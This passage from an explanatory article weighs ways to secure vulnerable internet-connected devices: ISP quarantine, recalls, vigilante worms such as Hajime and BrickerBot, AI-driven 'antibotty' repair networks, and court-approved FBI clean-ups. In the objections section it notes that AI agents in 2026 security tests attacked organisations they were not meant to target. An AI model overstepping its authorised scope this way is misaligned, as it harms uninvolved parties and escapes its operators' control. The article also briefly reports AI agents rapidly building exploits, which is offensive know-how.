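A firewall can only recognise attacks that its rules describe. When researchers publish a flaw, the firewall company has to write a rule and the owner has to install it, so the firewall needs the regular updates that the device never got. In Claroty's test, an AI agent took half an hour to turn firmware with known flaws into a working attack, which leaves little time to write and install a rule. Encrypted messages can also hide an attack from the firewall. The firewall is also a device with firmware and a password, so attackers can target it too. At the Polish wind farms,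 they came in through the firewalls, whose remote logins were open to the internet.

Cisco, which published Lee's advice, sells firewalls of this kind. Lee gives no costs or measured results, and he says installing the maker's patch is still the best option when there is one.

Lee also warns against relying on an air gap, a complete separation between a control system and every other network. Staff and contractors often bridge the gap to transfer data or make a quick repair, and these temporary connections tend to stay in place. Even a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, fails if someone runs a cable around it for convenience. Stuxnet crossed the gap at Natanz on USB drives. Lee advises owners to keep checking for breaches. A utility that believes its gap is perfect has little reason to look for a modem that a contractor left behind. An air gap can still be worth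 having, since it stops anyone who is only scanning the internet.

### Clean-up by internet providers

Internet providers can protect thousands of customers at once. The cheapest measure is to block incoming messages to services that home users seldom need, such as the remote logins Mirai used. This protects devices even if their owners don't know about the problem, but not if attackers reach them from inside the home. Providers can also stop their customers' devices from looking up the internet names of known control servers. This works poorly against botnets such as ToxNetV2, whose devices pass messages among themselves, or TuxBot, which generates new control addresses.

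A stronger measure is quarantine, in which the provider cuts a household with an infected device off from most of the internet and shows a page that explains the infection and how to remove it. The provider restores full access after the customer deals with the device.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested quarantine and email notices on customers of a medium-sized internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai. The study covered 220 customers and included a randomised trial. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had got rid of the infection. Emails alone made no visible difference compared with sending nothing.

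Even when nobody told the customers, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared, so out of 100 infected households, quarantine would leave 8 still infected after two weeks, compared with 26 to 42 without it. Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned up caught Mirai again in the next five months, although test devices in the researchers' laboratory caught it again within minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference.

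Newer malware would probably be harder to remove. Restarting a device is enough to clear Mirai, which helps explain why so many infections disappeared by themselves. Some customers ran antivirus software on their computers, which could not have removed Mirai from a camera. The x.cpe backdoor reinstalls itself, so the only useful advice on the quarantine page would be to unplug the device.

Providers have little reason to do this work. Suppose 10,000 customers have infected devices, half of them call for help, and each call costs $10. The provider pays $50,000 and annoys its customers, while most of the benefit goes to websites the devices would otherwise have attacked. A mistaken quarantine can also cut off someone who works from home or depends on an internet phone line, so the provider needs good evidence and staff who answer quickly. Some providers have acted anyway, as Telefónica Colombia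 seems to have done against Mirai.

### Recall and replacement

Replacing a device removes all its old flaws at once, which no filter can do, but owners are hard to find and persuade. After the 2016 attack on Dyn, the Chinese company Xiongmai announced a recall of some cameras in the United States. Xiongmai also supplied circuit boards and software to other camera brands, so many buyers had no reason to connect their cameras with the company.

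Providers know where their routers are, which makes replacement more practical for them, but it is expensive. If a router costs $50 to buy and deliver (an invented figure), replacing the 850,000 affected Proximus routers would cost $42.5 million. Proximus could reduce the cost by replacing routers gradually, as customers move house or change their contracts, but this would leave some households exposed for years.

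Unplugging a cheap camera may be the best defence, but few owners will do that while it still works, and a hospital can't simply unplug an infusion pump.

### Fixing devices without asking

If owners won't act and makers can't or won't, someone else could break into the vulnerable devices and make them safe. Two people or groups tried versions of this after Mirai appeared.

Researchers discovered the Hajime worm in October 2016, and it spread to around 300,000 devices. It closed the services that Mirai used to get in and displayed a message from its author: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." (A white hat is a well-intentioned hacker.) Researchers found no code in it for attacking websites. But the protection disappeared when a device restarted, and the anonymous author could have sent new instructions to all the devices at any time.

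BrickerBot was malware written to destroy poorly secured devices. It logged in to them and damaged their storage so badly that many stopped working. Its author, who retired in December 2017, claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by then, but nobody has confirmed that figure. A destroyed camera can't join a botnet, but its owner loses the camera and usually never learns why. The author also claimed responsibility for an attack that disrupted about 60,000 modems in India and cut off the victims' internet connections.

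*Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compares the internet to a body without an immune system and proposes "antibotty" networks, a name that combines "antibody" and "botnet". Every computer in a community would check the devices near it for malware. If it found an infected or vulnerable device, it could isolate the device, or break in and patch it before a criminal did. If no patch existed, nearby computers could cut off the device's connection.

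A computer in the home could often find a vulnerable device before a botnet does, because it needs to check only a few neighbouring devices, while the botnet has to search huge ranges of addresses. The proposal would also protect a mixed community of computers better than a uniform one, because computers with different software would notice different problems.

Madhavapeddy became more confident after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In an online discussion, he called beneficial attacks by AI models the only practical defence for the hundreds of millions of devices that nobody can easily upgrade. One reader answered that owners could disconnect them. Another replied, probably correctly for most households, that breaking into a device and patching it can be easier than working out which device in the house is at fault.

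The best argument for letting strangers repair these devices without permission is that intruders already have access to them. An owner whose television box is part of the Kimwolf botnet has already lost control of it, and a stranger's repair would leave the owner better off. The devices also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as the owners of websites flooded with traffic, so the device owner's wishes are not the only ones that count.

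### The objections

Breaking into someone's device without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the aim is to repair it. In the US it violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and in the UK it violates the Computer Misuse Act. Anyone who releases software that repairs devices this way could also have to pay for any damage it causes, in every country it reaches.

Repair software is likely to cause damage because it may be unable to determine over the network what a device does. Madhavapeddy and colleagues admit that one computer can't easily distinguish a pacemaker from a light bulb, and call their proposal a thought experiment partly for this reason. They suggest a hierarchy of controllers that would keep the repair software away from critical devices, but someone would still have to register every critical device correctly.

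A flaw can be diagnosed correctly and still be hard to repair safely. Someone repairing a router past its end of life would have to write a patch that the maker never wrote and try it on hardware that may vary from unit to unit. Even Forescout's researchers ruined a controller while adapting an attack with Claude. If a patch reached ten million devices and disabled one in 1,000 (an invented rate), it would leave 10,000 households or businesses with broken equipment. A temporary change in the device's memory would be safer, but it would disappear at the next restart, as the Hajime worm's changes did.

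Software that spreads is also hard to control. In 2003 the Welchia worm removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch, but it sent so much traffic while looking for more computers that it disrupted networks. The adaptive worm in Toronto started spreading again from one forgotten copy. An AI model that chose its own targets could also attack organisations it was not meant to, as agents did in the security tests of 2026.

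Criminals might also take over the protective network and use it as a botnet. They could learn new attacks from its warnings, so Madhavapeddy and colleagues suggest encrypting the warnings for trusted members only. This protects the information only if every trusted member is honest and secure.

### Clean-ups with a court's permission

Police have already changed strangers' devices legally, under much tighter limits. In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to delete malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had used the routers to hide its attacks on critical infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. A few weeks later the FBI removed a Russian military intelligence group from Ubiquiti routers and changed their settings to block remote access.

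In these cases, device owners had protections that BrickerBot's victims did not. A judge could see beforehand what the FBI planned to do and to which devices. The FBI tested its commands on the same kinds of router, didn't use software that spread by itself, and arranged for owners to be told. Owners who objected could undo the changes and knew which agency to complain to.

These limits also make the clean-ups less effective. The FBI did not repair the flaws in the routers that Volt Typhoon had infected, and restarting a router removed the temporary protection. Within a year, researchers reported that the group was rebuilding its botnet. An American court also can't authorise repairs to routers in Brazil.

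Japan has tried a milder approach. A law passed in 2018 lets a government research institute test whether devices in the country accept weak passwords. The institute doesn't change the devices. Internet providers pass its warnings on to the owners, who have to act on them themselves. Since emails had no visible effect in the Mirai trial, such warnings may achieve little unless providers do more than write to the owners.

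Getting permission in advance avoids much of the legal problem. A customer who accepts automatic updates lets the maker repair the device without asking each time, and a provider's contract can give similar permission for a rented router. This is much easier to arrange for new devices than for old ones. A court could in principle authorise someone to repair all the models that Tay and colleagues found were vulnerable even with the newest firmware installed, but someone would first have to write and test a repair for each model.
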